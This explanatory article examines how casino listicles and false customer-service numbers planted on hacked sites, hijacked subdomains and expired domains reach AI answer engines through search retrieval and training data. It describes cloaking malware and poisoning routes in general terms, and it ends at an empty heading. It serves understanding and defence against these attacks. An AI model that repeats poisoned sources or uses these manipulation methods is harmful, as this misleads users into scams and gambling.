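# Listicles planted on hacked websites to influence what language models learn and cite

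## What is planted, and the two ways it can reach an AI answer

A planted listicle is a ranked "best of" article that someone puts on another person's website without permission. Many of these articles rank online casinos, and chatbots have cited some of them when people asked for a business recommendation.

Suppose a small charity runs a lunch club for pensioners and has a website that a volunteer built years ago. One night somebody breaks into the site and adds a page titled "The 10 best online casinos". Nobody at the charity notices, because the menu doesn't link to the page and the homepage looks the same. Three weeks later, a man in another city asks a chatbot where to play online slots. The chatbot names a casino and links to the lunch club's website next to the name.

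The casino page is a *listicle*, an article in the form of a list, in this case a ranking. The charity's website is a *compromised site*, a working website on which an outsider has published or changed content without the owner's permission. The chatbot is an *answer engine*, an AI system that searches the web and writes one answer from what it finds, usually with links. Each link is a *citation*, which identifies a page the engine shows as a source but does not prove that the casino's name came from that page.

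Getting content into AI answers is now a business called *generative engine optimization* (GEO), which means writing or placing content so that answer engines will retrieve, cite or repeat it. The paper that introduced the term, *GEO* (2023), dealt with publishers who improve their own pages. Legitimate edits such as adding quotations and statistics helped, and the best methods raised a source's visibility in the answers by up to 40%. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a paid GEO operation in China, where the internet regulator has named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of *data poisoning*, meaning the placing of content in a model's training data or retrieved sources to change its output. The term "GEO" can therefore refer to anything from improving a product page to breaking into a website.

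### The route through search

When the man asks about slots, the answer engine usually has a model turn his question into several search queries rather than searching for his exact words. Google explains in its guide for site owners that when someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the system may search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" at the same time. The search system then finds pages for each query, ranks them and passes text from them to the model, which writes the answer. Fetching pages at the time of the question is called *retrieval*.

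The charity's casino page can therefore affect an answer only if it is in the index that the engine searches, matches one of the rewritten queries and ranks high enough for the model to read it. The model then has to use something from it.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to ChatGPT's model through OpenAI's programming interface, 13 times each, and recorded the searches as well as the answers. A typical search call contained about four queries. For each question, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first, compared with 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. All 22,315 cited addresses had come from its search results.

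The searches are also very unstable. Two runs of the same question on the same day had 2.7% of their queries in common and 15% of their cited pages. If someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot citing the lunch club and nobody else can reproduce it an hour later, that is roughly what these numbers predict. It is no sign of a fake. (Chen and Koudas used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and asked nothing about gambling, so the exact percentages may not carry over to casino questions or to the ChatGPT app.)

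### The route through training

The same casino page can also reach a model through the web pages it learns from before its release. A crawler, a program that copies web pages, saves the page from the charity's site. The copy may end up in Common Crawl, a public archive from which developers build many *training corpora*, the bodies of text that models learn from. Software strips out menus and other elements around the main text. Filters then discard much of the text, such as pages from blocklisted addresses or pages with low quality scores. The developer trains the model on what remains.

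Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that some sequences of words become more likely than others. It does not store the casino page as a document for the model to look up later. If enough surviving text puts a casino's name next to "best online slots", the model may produce that name without searching.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) multiply three probabilities for this route: that an outsider can get text onto a page, that the text survives crawling and extraction, and that it passes the filters. They studied user comments, where the outsider adds a few lines below someone else's article. On a hacked page, the intruder can already place text, but the whole page is now spam, with no honest article around it to help it past a filter. We can therefore infer little about the lunch club from their estimate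 for comments.

A single crawl can start the page on both routes. OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot to crawl for ChatGPT's search and GPTBot to crawl for training. A site owner can admit one and refuse the other in robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch. If a site admits both, as a charity unaware of robots.txt probably does, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

### Telling the routes apart

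The easiest difference to see between the two routes is speed. Tang and colleagues mention a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026, in which a GEO service got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. A month earlier, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating competition that never took place. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) recounts that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI summaries above search results) then presented him as the world's best hot-dog-eating tech journalist. Neither case involved a hacked site, but both show how fast retrieval can pick up a new page. The training route has no effect until a developer has built a corpus from a crawl that includes the page, trained a model on it and released that model, so a casino name that first appears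 on the web on Monday and in an answer on Friday came through search.

Sources are a less reliable clue. Retrieval often adds a link to the answer and training never does, but a name without a link could still have come from retrieval. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, 46% of the time no cited page named it either. They attribute this largely to the model's memory, and at equal citation support, brands that the model named without searching had 5.8 times the odds of being mentioned. But they checked only cited pages. ChatGPT also reads about twenty pages per question that it does not cite, and a name could come from one of those.

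The two routes can also combine. Chen and Koudas found that when the model already associated a brand with a question, ChatGPT included that brand in its searches in 67% of cases, against 11% otherwise. A brand name learned in training can therefore lead ChatGPT to retrieve pages about that brand, although they showed only a correlation.

The difference matters most when someone tries to undo an error. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to fake copies of British shops such as Dunelm and Russell & Bromley. OpenAI confirmed that it had permanently removed the reported sites from ChatGPT's search index, according to Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*. The fake shops had their own addresses, so this case did not involve hacked sites either. A trained model has no such entry to delete, and Graf and colleagues warn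 that repairing it may require retraining from scratch. If the lunch club deletes its casino page, new visits will find nothing, but any archived copy will remain, as will whatever a finished model learned from it.

People often confuse the two routes, as in the coverage of those fake shops. Anna Jones of Ask Silver told the Guardian that someone might have "poisoned" the AI model. Shah took this to mean fake pages in "the data ChatGPT uses", which could describe either route. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*, took it to mean malicious content in the training data. Neither article offers evidence about training data, and OpenAI made its fix in the search index, so retrieval is the more likely route.

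### Five practices that look alike

A ranking of casinos on an unrelated site isn't necessarily a hacker's work. Three other explanations involve no intrusion, and a fourth involves a kind of squatting that many site owners have never heard of.

The squatting targets subdomains, the addresses such as events.example.org that an organisation sets up under its main name. The organisation points the subdomain at a rented cloud service, later gives up the service, and forgets to delete the pointer. An outsider who takes over the abandoned service then controls what appears at the organisation's address. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, found 20,904 such hijacks in about three years of monitoring, and 75% of the pages they collected contained search-engine spam, much of it about gambling. Such hijacks continue, and Rudgers (2026), in *Dangling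 CNAMEs*, describes a large campaign against university subdomains, including some at UC Berkeley and Columbia. Slashdot's *Abandoned Subdomains from Major Institutions Hijacked for AI-Generated Spam* summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media that found spam from subdomains of Nvidia, Stanford and others in Google's AI Overviews.

The examples for expired domains and paid placements below come from the spam policies of Google.

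| Practice | Who controls the site | Whom it deceives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page on a hacked site | The owner runs the site, but an intruder controls the planted page | The owner, the engines and the readers | The lunch club |
| Hijacked abandoned subdomain | The organisation owns the name, but an outsider controls what appears there | The organisation, the engines, and readers who trust the name | The Nvidia and Stanford subdomains |
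| Repurposed expired domain | A new owner, who bought the lapsed address | Engines that still credit the old reputation, and readers who remember the old owner | Casino content on a former elementary school's site |
| Paid placement on a willing site | The host, which agreed to publish | Readers, if nobody discloses the payment, and engines that credit the host's reputation. The host knows | A "best casinos" advertising page on a medical site |
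| A company's ranking of itself on its own site | The company | Readers and engines that take it for an independent comparison | A software firm that puts itself above its rivals |

The hacked page and the paid placement are the hardest to tell apart because the difference is whether the site's owner gave permission, which a screenshot can't show. A "best casinos" page on a clinic's website looks the same whether the clinic took money for it or doesn't know it exists.

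People also disagree about which of these practices are acceptable. Digitaloft, search-marketing specialist James Brockbank's firm, accepts self-rankings and calls paid placements "questionable, but arguably playing the game", but considers the use of hacked sites and expired domains unacceptable. Google is stricter about paid placements and may act against a third-party page published mainly to exploit the host site's standing in search, even if the host agreed to it. Google's definition of spam now also includes attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search.

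The operation that Tang and colleagues studied does not fit any row of the table. In it, a GEO vendor publishes through accounts it controls on platforms where anybody can post. The operation involved 1,985 accounts and an inferred 466,357 promotional articles. It is closest to paid placement, except that no editor agreed to any particular article. It is also far better documented than listicles on hacked sites, but its figures do not apply to them.

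### Three claims that need different evidence

"Hackers are using casino lists to manipulate ChatGPT" combines three claims: that someone planted the page, that an AI system used it, and that whoever planted it did so to influence AI answers. All three may be true, but each needs its own evidence.

The best evidence that a page was planted is confirmation from the site's owner. Frieß and colleagues notified more than 300 organisations that their addresses had been hijacked, and report that these organisations confirmed it. Brockbank traced ChatGPT recommendations to casino listicles on sites that looked hacked to him. His case is plausible, but he reports no confirmation from the owners.

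Whether an AI system used the page is only partly visible. A citation shows that the engine retrieved the page and displayed it. Tang and colleagues went further, and they state what each of their measures cannot show. To measure exposure, they counted how many of the retrievable pages cited by nine engines came from the network, and found between 4.5% and 20%, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. On eight of the engines, 52% of answers named the network's client, compared with 68% for the category leader. This is only an association, because an engine might have named the client anyway.

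Repeated wording is stronger evidence. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it described "one king and four queens" in two of three runs, and 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had that hierarchy or the winning brand in their titles. The phrase is so odd that it probably came from those references. In the lunch club's case, the equivalent would be an unusual bonus offer or slogan that appears on both the planted page and in the chatbot's answer.

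A bad recommendation alone is weak evidence that someone planted a page to influence the chatbot. ABP Live's *AI Chatbots Now Suggest Illegal Casinos* describes a Guardian test in which five chatbots all suggested casinos with no licence to operate in the UK, but the article doesn't mention planted pages.

Purpose is the hardest to establish, because there is nearly always a more ordinary explanation. Frieß and colleagues started monitoring in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and within months they were finding hijacked addresses with thousands of spam pages. The usual aim was to rank in search engines and send visitors on to sites that pay for traffic. A casino listicle from 2026 may have had the same aim, and an answer engine may have picked it up by chance. Brockbank acknowledges that someone may have made his examples "for links". An advertisement, an order or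 an invoice would be better evidence of purpose. Tang and colleagues had such evidence for the network they studied. Vendors openly advertise placement as a way to get recommended by AI assistants, and the researchers bought two articles for a fictitious company from one of them. Brockbank has no comparable evidence for the casino pages.

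## How the pages are put on other people's websites

People were selling links on hacked websites long before anyone sold places in AI answers. Search engines treat a link from one site to another as a recommendation, and they give more weight to links from respected sites. A casino that no respectable site would link to can pay someone to insert a link on a respected site that has been hacked.

BuzzFeed News investigated this trade in 2019. One victim, Molly Stillman, had been writing a lifestyle blog since 2007. Somebody got in through the administrator login and inserted text and links, including links to pornography, into 500 of her roughly 2,000 posts. She found out only when she opened a few old posts to update them. Someone also hacked the website of OutRage!, a British LGBTQ rights group, around 2014, and the group learned of it from the reporters about five years later.

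Some of the insertions already came close to a planted recommendation. Someone rewrote a sentence in a 2010 post by the marketing consultant Chris Brogan so that he appeared to thank "my friends at" SERPninja, a company that sells links. An archived copy from 2017 doesn't contain those words. The altered post would give a language model no indication that Brogan never wrote them.

### Why spammers want someone else's site

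Buyers want links on hacked sites mainly because those sites have an established reputation, which a new casino site lacks. Sebborn's *How Fraudsters Are Poisoning Search Results to Promote Phishing Sites* describes Hacklink, a marketplace where buyers pick from thousands of compromised sites and choose which links to insert. Addresses ending in .gov can cost more. Buyers also like national endings, because Google favours those sites in searches from the same country. SC Media's *Massive HaxorSEO backlink marketplace examined* reports that a rival market, HaxorSEO, lists mostly domains that are 15 to 20 years old and scores each one for authority and for the risk that someone will flag it as spam.

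Using hacked sites is also cheap. Spamhaus's *Wordpress compromises* (2021) noted that stealing a domain costs less than buying one. Hacklink's listings start at $1, and HaxorSEO charges $6 per link. Sape, the Russian marketplace at the centre of the BuzzFeed News investigation, charged from under a cent to about $17.70 per week or month. These prices are for links, so they may be a poor guide to the cost of a whole article. One group selling gambling promotion in Turkey claims access to more than 15,000 compromised sites. Sebborn thinks the real number is higher, though sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

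Buying links through middlemen also lets companies deny responsibility for them. When BuzzFeed News showed the head of SERPninja a list of hacked sites that linked to his company, he blamed employees who had bought links through marketplaces. He said he assumed many of Sape's links were "somehow hacked" and that checking them wasn't really his company's responsibility. The head of another company, whose link had appeared on Stillman's blog, blamed consultants he had hired. Sape said that most of its users owned their sites and that it blocked confirmed hackers. So the casino at the top of a planted listicle may have ordered it, may have hired an agency that bought it without asking questions, or may know nothing about it.

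A listing on one of these markets doesn't prove that anyone hacked the site. The reporters emailed a sample of sites from a leaked seller's spreadsheet, and just over 20% of those they contacted said they had been hacked. At least one site on Sape was an expired domain that a Russian marketer had acquired and left looking exactly as it had before.

### What an intruder leaves behind

Intruders run scripts that search the web for sites with outdated software, so they may not have chosen the lunch club in particular. A website that a volunteer built years ago is the kind of site they find. Many of these sites run on WordPress, a free program for building and editing websites.

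Intruders change hacked sites in very different ways. *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site*, one of three cases that the website-security company Sucuri wrote up in 2026, describes an intruder who added code to the bottom of a genuine file that the site needed to work. When a search crawler visited, the code fetched gambling text from another server and sent it to the crawler in place of the real page. The site therefore held no gambling page for its owner to find, and the spammer could change the text without accessing the site again.

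Sucuri's *Shadow Directories* describes a WordPress site where an intruder had created folders named after the site's own pages, such as About Us and Contact Us. An address ending in "/about-us/" normally has no folder behind it, because WordPress assembles the page from a database, but if a folder with that name exists, the server uses it instead. Each of the intruder's folders held a saved copy of the real page, a casino page, and a small program that selected which one to show. The owner saw the right text in the WordPress editor, and Sucuri's staff found the right text in the database. The casino page also carried product ratings and prices in a machine-readable format, to make its entry in Google look like one for a highly rated product.

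Other intruders install a plugin, an add-on that gives WordPress extra functions. Monarx's *High Persistence WordPress SEO Spam Toolkit* (2026) analyzes one whose listed author is "WordPress Contributors". The plugin creates an administrator account and hides it from the list of users. It then publishes gambling posts that don't appear on the homepage, in the site's own search or in the list of posts that the owner edits. Anyone with the exact address can still open them. Crawlers need links from other websites to find these posts, and the link trade can supply them.

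An owner who tries to delete one of these posts gets the error message "This post cannot be deleted." The toolkit also stores copies of itself in nine hidden folders, and any one copy can restore the others the next time somebody loads a page. Software like this may be the reason a casino post keeps coming back after the owner removes it.

The toolkit also deletes rival spam. Whenever an administrator opens a page in the site's control panel, the toolkit searches the site's posts for words about gambling, pornography and piracy, and permanently deletes up to 10,000 matches, excluding its own posts. Monarx concludes that the developer expected to find sites that other spammers had already hacked. So two casino pages on the same charity's site may come from unrelated groups. The toolkit could also delete genuine posts that contain these words, such as a charity's advice on gambling addiction.

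Imunify360's *We Analyzed the 20 Most Common Fake WordPress Plugins* covers the 20 that the company's scanners detected most often across more than 65 million domains. Nineteen hid themselves from the plugin list, and six both created hidden administrators and removed competing malware. Only one was mainly used for link spam, and another was made to hide spam posts that other malware had created. So although a hidden plugin strongly suggests that a site has been hacked, it is only weak evidence of a planted listicle.

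Intruders can also get in through upload forms. blueteamcoolteam's *Telegram Handles, Binary-Encoded PHP, and a Relay Shell*, a post on a security researcher's personal blog, examines a WordPress site with a plugin that let anyone upload files without logging in. The intruder used it to install a tiny fake plugin and then a much larger program for managing the site's files. Six attempts to gain remote control of the server followed, so listicles were probably not the aim. If a form publishes whatever visitors send, a spammer may not have to break in and can just upload a document, such as a PDF with a false phone number.

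Some attackers alter pages as the server sends them out, so an owner who inspects only the website's files and database would find nothing wrong. They can do this on Microsoft's web server, IIS, by installing a malicious add-on module. Cisco Talos' *From PDB Strings to MaaS* traces one version of such a module, BadIIS, through builds dated from September 2021 to January 2026. Talos thinks its developer probably sells it to several Chinese-speaking groups. It comes with a separate program in which the buyer sets the links to insert and the pages to show to crawlers. eSecurity Planet reports more than 1,800 Windows servers infected with BadIIS in *1,800+ Windows Servers Hit by BADIIS SEO Malware*. Red Hot Cyber counts at least 65 compromised servers in a smaller campaign, GhostRedirector, which showed Google's crawler altered pages that promoted gambling sites.

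### The Nvidia subdomain

The best-known case of 2025 probably involved no break-in. According to 404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?*, a spam operation had put more than 62,000 AI-generated articles on events.nsv.nvidia.com, an address that Nvidia seemed to have abandoned. The pornographic titles got the attention, but many articles simply recommended restaurants and beauty salons. Someone discovered the operation when a DuckDuckGo search for the best cat cafes in Portland returned a result from Nvidia.

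The same operation had taken over addresses belonging to Stanford, the US broadcaster NPR and the US government's vaccines.gov. The sites had different names, but all credited their articles to "Ashley", with the same photograph, and used the same legal pages.

According to Pixel Envy's *A.I. Slop Squatters*, the technologist Andy Baio found that nearly every subdomain pointed to a different rented address in Amazon's cloud, each with its own copy of WordPress. Baio wasn't sure of the cause. A commenter on the 404 Media article suggested that the organisations had forgotten to remove entries from DNS, the system that translates website names into machines' numerical addresses. Readers on Slashdot added that cloud companies return an address to a shared pool when a customer gives it up, and a spammer could then obtain it. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but the explanation fits both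 Baio's findings and the hijacks that Frieß and colleagues had confirmed with the victims.

If this explanation is right, the trace would be the forgotten DNS entry, not altered files or hidden accounts on Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia told 404 Media that the site was "totally unaffiliated" with the company. That may well have been true of the server, but the domain name was Nvidia's. The site went offline less than two hours after the reporter's enquiry.

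These articles also reached Google's AI Overview, which described "Thumpers Cat Cafe" in Portland as "a popular destination for cat lovers", although no such cafe exists. The search result came from a University of California, Riverside address, and its link was already dead, so Google was still repeating the planted text after the page had gone. The invented name is good evidence that the answer drew on the spam, because there was no real cafe for other sources to describe.

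It is much less clear that anyone intended this. TechRadar's *US government vaccine hub, other sites abused in cyberattack* found no malware and no obvious purpose. But the articles look like an attempt to collect search traffic, because people who clicked through from a search engine landed on a marketing site, and 404 Media thought the spammers had probably generated the articles from lists of popular searches.

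### Pages that only some crawlers receive

In several of the cases above, the owner and the search engine saw different pages. Showing crawlers different content from what human visitors see is called *cloaking*.

Software that requests a web page identifies itself with a short text called the *user agent*. For Google's main crawler, this text includes the word "Googlebot". The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes malicious code that delivers manipulated content when it finds this word. The code in the altered file Sucuri described also looked for the crawlers of Bing and the Chinese search engine Baidu, and showed all other visitors the normal site.

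Anyone can send a false user agent, though getting a clean page in response doesn't prove that a site hasn't been hacked, because some malicious code also checks whether the visitor is really Google's crawler. In the case of the fake folders, Sucuri saw the casino page as soon as its staff set a browser to identify itself as Googlebot. That would have failed on the site described in Sucuri's *Malware Intercepts Googlebot via IP-Verified Conditional Logic*, where an intruder had changed the main file so that it also compared each visitor's IP address with a stored list of Google's addresses. If a visitor claimed to be Googlebot but came from any other address, the script sent them to the normal homepage and recorded a "Fake GoogleBot detected" error. The link-spam plugin in Imunify360's sample also verified Google's crawler, by looking up the name registered for its IP address.

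How a page is hidden also determines which AI systems can receive it. According to Kinsta, a web-hosting company, AI companies' crawlers have their own user agents. OpenAI's include GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for opening pages live when someone asks about them.

Suppose the lunch club's website shows the casino page only to Google's crawler. Google then indexes that page, and its AI Overviews can draw on it. OAI-SearchBot, GPTBot and Common Crawl's crawler get the lunch menu at the same address, so the casino page stays out of any training corpus built from GPTBot's or Common Crawl's copies.

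| How the intruder hides the casino text | Google's crawler receives | OpenAI's crawlers receive | A person visiting the site sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the page out of menus and lists | The casino page, if it finds a link | The casino page, if they find a link | Nothing unusual, unless they have the exact address |
| Places the text off-screen or gives it nearly the same colour as the background | The casino text | The casino text | What looks like the normal page |
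| Checks the user agent for Googlebot | The casino page | The normal page | The normal page |
| Checks the user agent and the IP address | The casino page | The normal page | The normal page, even with a false user agent |

This follows from how the code works, but nobody appears to have tested it on a compromised site. An answer engine that buys or copies Google's results could still pick up the casino text from Google's short description of the page, even if it received the lunch menu when it opened the link. A carelessly written check for any user agent containing "bot" would also send the casino page to GPTBot.

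James Brockbank of Digitaloft was able to open and screenshot the casino pages that ChatGPT had cited, so their content wasn't being shown only to Google. One page looked blank, but only because its text was white on a white background. Sucuri's cases are well documented, but they are poor evidence of how ChatGPT came to cite the pages Brockbank found.

An intruder could cloak a page for AI crawlers instead, showing casino listicles to GPTBot and the normal site to Google. As of October 2026, no published analysis of malware from a hacked website appears to name an AI crawler as a target. webhosting.today's *The File Nobody Watches* (2026) recounts that the security company SPLX demonstrated the technique in October 2025. A single line of code gave AI crawlers invented content, which they then repeated as fact. The demonstration did not involve a hacked site.

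Security companies have instead found people who pretend to be AI crawlers. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* reports visits under six forged crawler names from 824 addresses between 28 July and 23 August 2026. None of the addresses belonged to the AI companies. A visit from "GPTBot" in the lunch club's server log therefore doesn't prove on its own that OpenAI copied the casino page.

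### Were the pages meant for AI systems at all?

Spammers may have made many of these pages only for search rankings, as they did on the hijacked subdomains that Frieß and colleagues monitored. In the first days of 2023, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (2023) described hacked sites from the same period that showed identical links only to Google, to push those links up the search results. ChatGPT had been released weeks earlier and couldn't yet search the web, so it couldn't have cited pages it found there. WithSecure's *WEBJACK*, on a more recent campaign against Windows web servers, also gives links and rankings as the main purpose of the hidden text. The cloaking suggests the same purpose, since a spammer who wanted ChatGPT to read a page would have little reason to hide it from OpenAI's crawlers.

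However, someone trying to influence chatbots might use the same methods. Recorded Future's *How Threat Actors Are Rizzing Up Your AI for Profit* argues that old search spam techniques can also influence AI answers, without any sophisticated new attack. The way a page got onto a site therefore doesn't show whether it was meant to influence chatbots.

A page's content sometimes helps show whether it was made for Google or for chatbots. One listicle that Digitaloft found, on the website of a coalition of youth organisations, ranked online casinos for British players without linking to any of them. Its only outbound link had the text "casinos not on GamStop" (GamStop is the scheme through which people in Britain bar themselves from gambling sites) and led to a country hotel's old web address, which now appears to host casino content. A page meant for chatbots would only have to name the casinos,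 whereas buyers on Sape and Hacklink pay for links with carefully chosen words. This page was therefore more likely made for Google, and the ranking may be filler around the link.

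## Cases in which AI systems cited planted pages

The casino ranking on the youth coalition's website is one of seven pages that James Brockbank shows in his 2025 report for Digitaloft. He had spent a few months studying the sources ChatGPT cites when it recommends businesses, and he focused on online casinos partly because he found so many suspicious pages there. His report remains the main public evidence that ChatGPT has cited casino listicles on apparently hacked websites.

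### The pages that ChatGPT cited

When Brockbank asked for "the best place to play online slots", ChatGPT's sources included a page on a California domestic violence attorney's website. He checked whether she had given up the address and someone else had bought it, but her homepage had reviews from the previous few weeks, her social media profiles were active, and she had a licence to practise law. He concluded that somebody had hacked her site and added the page. He is probably right, since a domestic violence attorney has little reason to rank casinos.

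The youth coalition's page came up when Brockbank asked about the best online casinos in the UK, and he found many other casino pages on the same site. His evidence about who runs this site is weaker. He asked ChatGPT to describe the coalition, but its description can't show whether the coalition still controls its web address. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes the site as "once affiliated" with a youth coalition, which would suggest that it had a new owner. Brockbank instead calls it hacked, and TechRadar offers no evidence of its own.

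He also found a page about the "best online slots UK 2025" on the website of a summer camp in the United States. Its text was white on a white background, so ChatGPT could read a ranking that parents couldn't see. The hidden text suggests a hack, but the camp might also have sold the page to an advertiser and wanted to hide it from parents.

The other four pages were on repurposed expired domains. When Brockbank asked about no-deposit casinos, which give new players some credit before they deposit money, ChatGPT cited the old address of NVA, an arts charity that closed in 2018. He identified the former owner through the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of websites. About 9,100 other domains linked to the address, including those of the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg. The page promoted casinos outside GamStop, the UK scheme that lets people bar themselves from online gambling, so the citation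 could have led those people back to gambling.

ChatGPT cited three more addresses of this kind when he asked for the best bookmakers. They had belonged to a drug and alcohol charity, another charity and a British bag retailer. So more than half of the examples in the best-known report on hacked-site listicles are not cases of hacking.

### What Brockbank's report leaves open

Brockbank's examples include three citations of apparently hacked sites, but he doesn't report how many questions he asked. He also chose the questions by hand, in an industry he already knew was full of spam, and published the answers that had suspicious sources. The examples therefore show that ChatGPT sometimes cited such pages, but not how often.

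Brockbank infers that the sites were hacked, but he reports neither confirmation from the owners nor an examination of their servers. He also becomes more certain than his added evidence justifies. After the attorney's page he writes that he thinks the site was hacked, and after the summer camp's page he writes that there is "no doubt" about all three.

He did not name the casinos that benefited, to avoid exposing any one brand's tactics. Without the names, readers can't compare ChatGPT's answers with the cited pages to tell whether it took its recommendations from the listicles.

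Brockbank also says there is no question that ChatGPT chose these pages because of the reputation of their web addresses, and he adds that every page carried a date within the previous month. But he looked only at pages that ChatGPT had cited. To test his explanation, he would also need to know about similar casino rankings, on less respected sites or with older dates, that ChatGPT found but did not cite.

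Brockbank accepts that someone may have made the pages for links, but he argues that ChatGPT shouldn't cite them whatever their purpose. That's a reasonable complaint about the product, but the purpose matters to the claim that hackers are targeting ChatGPT, which is roughly TechRadar's headline. Search Engine Journal is more careful and attributes the conclusions to Brockbank's analysis. Both articles pass on his findings, so they shouldn't count as further evidence for them.

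### False customer-service numbers

Phone number scams provide better evidence that planted text can get into a chatbot's answer, although the pages involved aren't listicles. Scammers post their own phone number on websites that people trust and claim that it belongs to an airline, a bank or a payment app. A chatbot could have learned a casino's name from thousands of ordinary pages, but a scammer's number presented as an airline's should appear only where scammers, or people fooled by them, have put it.

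ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's analysts searched Bing for a way to contact a travel company. One of the first results was a PDF with a false contact number on a University of Michigan file-sharing site. Dozens of similar PDFs about companies in other industries had appeared there in the previous 24 hours. The analysts also found false contact details on the sites of several other universities and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. The scammers then copied the material to sites where anyone can post, such as the book-review site Goodreads.

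ZeroFox's screenshots show the same phone number in a document on a University of Texas site and in an AI answer from Google. The company says it got the same result with other phone numbers, websites and brands, but it doesn't say how many attempts failed. It isn't clear that anyone broke into the universities' systems. ZeroFox advises the universities to add a login or a check for automated visitors to their upload pages, which suggests that some of these pages accepted files from anyone.

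In December 2025 the security company Aurascape announced what it believed to be the first real campaign of this kind, although ZeroFox had described a very similar one five months earlier. Aurascape's researchers asked an AI assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as Perplexity, for the official Emirates reservations number. The assistant gave them the number of a scam call centre and called it official. When they asked about booking a flight with British Airways, they got the same number. Competing airlines are unlikely to share a reservations line, so this is strong evidence that the answers drew on planted text. Google's AI Overview also gave several false Emirates numbers, with booking instructions.

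The scammers had put their numbers on hacked government and university sites and on WordPress blogs, and also in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews, which require no hacking. In some tests, the AI systems drew on pages that contained false numbers but still gave the airline's correct one, which shows that an AI system can use a planted page as a source without repeating the scammer's number. Aurascape's lead researcher expects more of these bad sources to affect answers in time, but the correct answers could also mean that the systems had read the false numbers and rejected them.

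Gizmodo ran a quick test of its own and couldn't get a false phone number. Perplexity warned that numbers in search results and PDFs were often spam, and it directed the reporter to the airline's website. Perplexity may have improved its answers after Aurascape's research, or the reporter's query may have returned different sources.

Graphika, a company that investigates deceptive activity online, found PDFs that listed false support numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. The PDFs were on subdomains of 14 websites that Graphika considers likely compromised, including local government and university sites. In the case it describes in most detail, an AI Overview combined genuine advice with a number from these PDFs and presented the number as a main contact for Apple Pay. The scammers targeted people who wanted to report a fraud and could be persuaded to hand over their account details.

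Graphika found the same number in near-identical scams dating back to at least November 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release. So the scam began as ordinary search spam and later appeared in AI summaries. The AI Overview probably got the number through retrieval, because Graphika reports that the Overview drew on the PDFs, but a number that has been online for so long could also have entered a model's training data.

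Vigilance Security made the largest claim, about a campaign it described in September 2026 and named "Dark Sourcery". Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that the researchers detected attacks misusing the names of 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts were appearing every day on government and university websites and on social networks. The scammers put emojis and unusual characters into phone numbers to get past filters, but AI systems could still read the numbers.

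Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages and called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. The calls show that at least some of the numbers led to fraudsters.

The figure of 374 counts the brands that scammers impersonated, not the brands for which a chatbot gave out a false number. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that the figure comes from Vigilance Security's own research and isn't an independent census of the web.

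The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were out of scope for its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's responses vary from one query to the next. Chen and Koudas did find such variation, but OpenAI will reject many accurate reports about planted sources if it accepts only results that it can repeat on demand. It would learn more by asking the question fifty times and counting how often the false number appears.

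| Findings from | What someone planted | Where it was | System that cited or repeated it | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitaloft | Casino and bookmaker listicles | Three sites that look hacked and four repurposed expired domains | ChatGPT | None reported |
| ZeroFox | False customer-service numbers | University and government sites, and sites open to user posts | Google's AI results | ZeroFox reports the same result with other numbers, but gives no count |
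| Aurascape | False airline numbers | Hacked sites, YouTube and Yelp | Perplexity and Google's AI Overview | Gizmodo got no false number |
| Graphika | False support numbers for payment apps | 14 sites, likely hacked | An AI Overview | None reported |
| Vigilance Security, as told by Globes | False contact details for 374 brands | Government and university sites, and social networks | Google's and OpenAI's systems, according to the researchers | OpenAI called the findings not reproducible |

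A false number in an AI system's answer shows that planted text reached the answer, but usually not which copy the system used. The same number may appear both in a PDF on a hacked university site and in a Yelp review. Graphika comes closest to linking an answer to hacked sites in particular, but it is only likely that those sites were hacked.

The results for phone numbers may not carry over to casino rankings either. Few genuine pages give an American reservations number for Emirates, so a planted page has little competition. But thousands of pages rank online casinos, and a planted listicle has to outrank many of them before ChatGPT reads it.

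Most of the companies behind these findings also have something to sell. Graphika ends its article by offering a demonstration of its platform, and Aurascape advises companies to monitor their employees' use of AI, which its software does. Digitaloft works in search marketing, and Brockbank tells readers that studying these tactics can help them get their own businesses recommended. A company with a product to promote has a reason to publish the searches that produced a scam number and leave out the ones that didn't, so its examples don't show how common the problem is, even if the screenshots are genuine.

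### How often AI systems show harmful links

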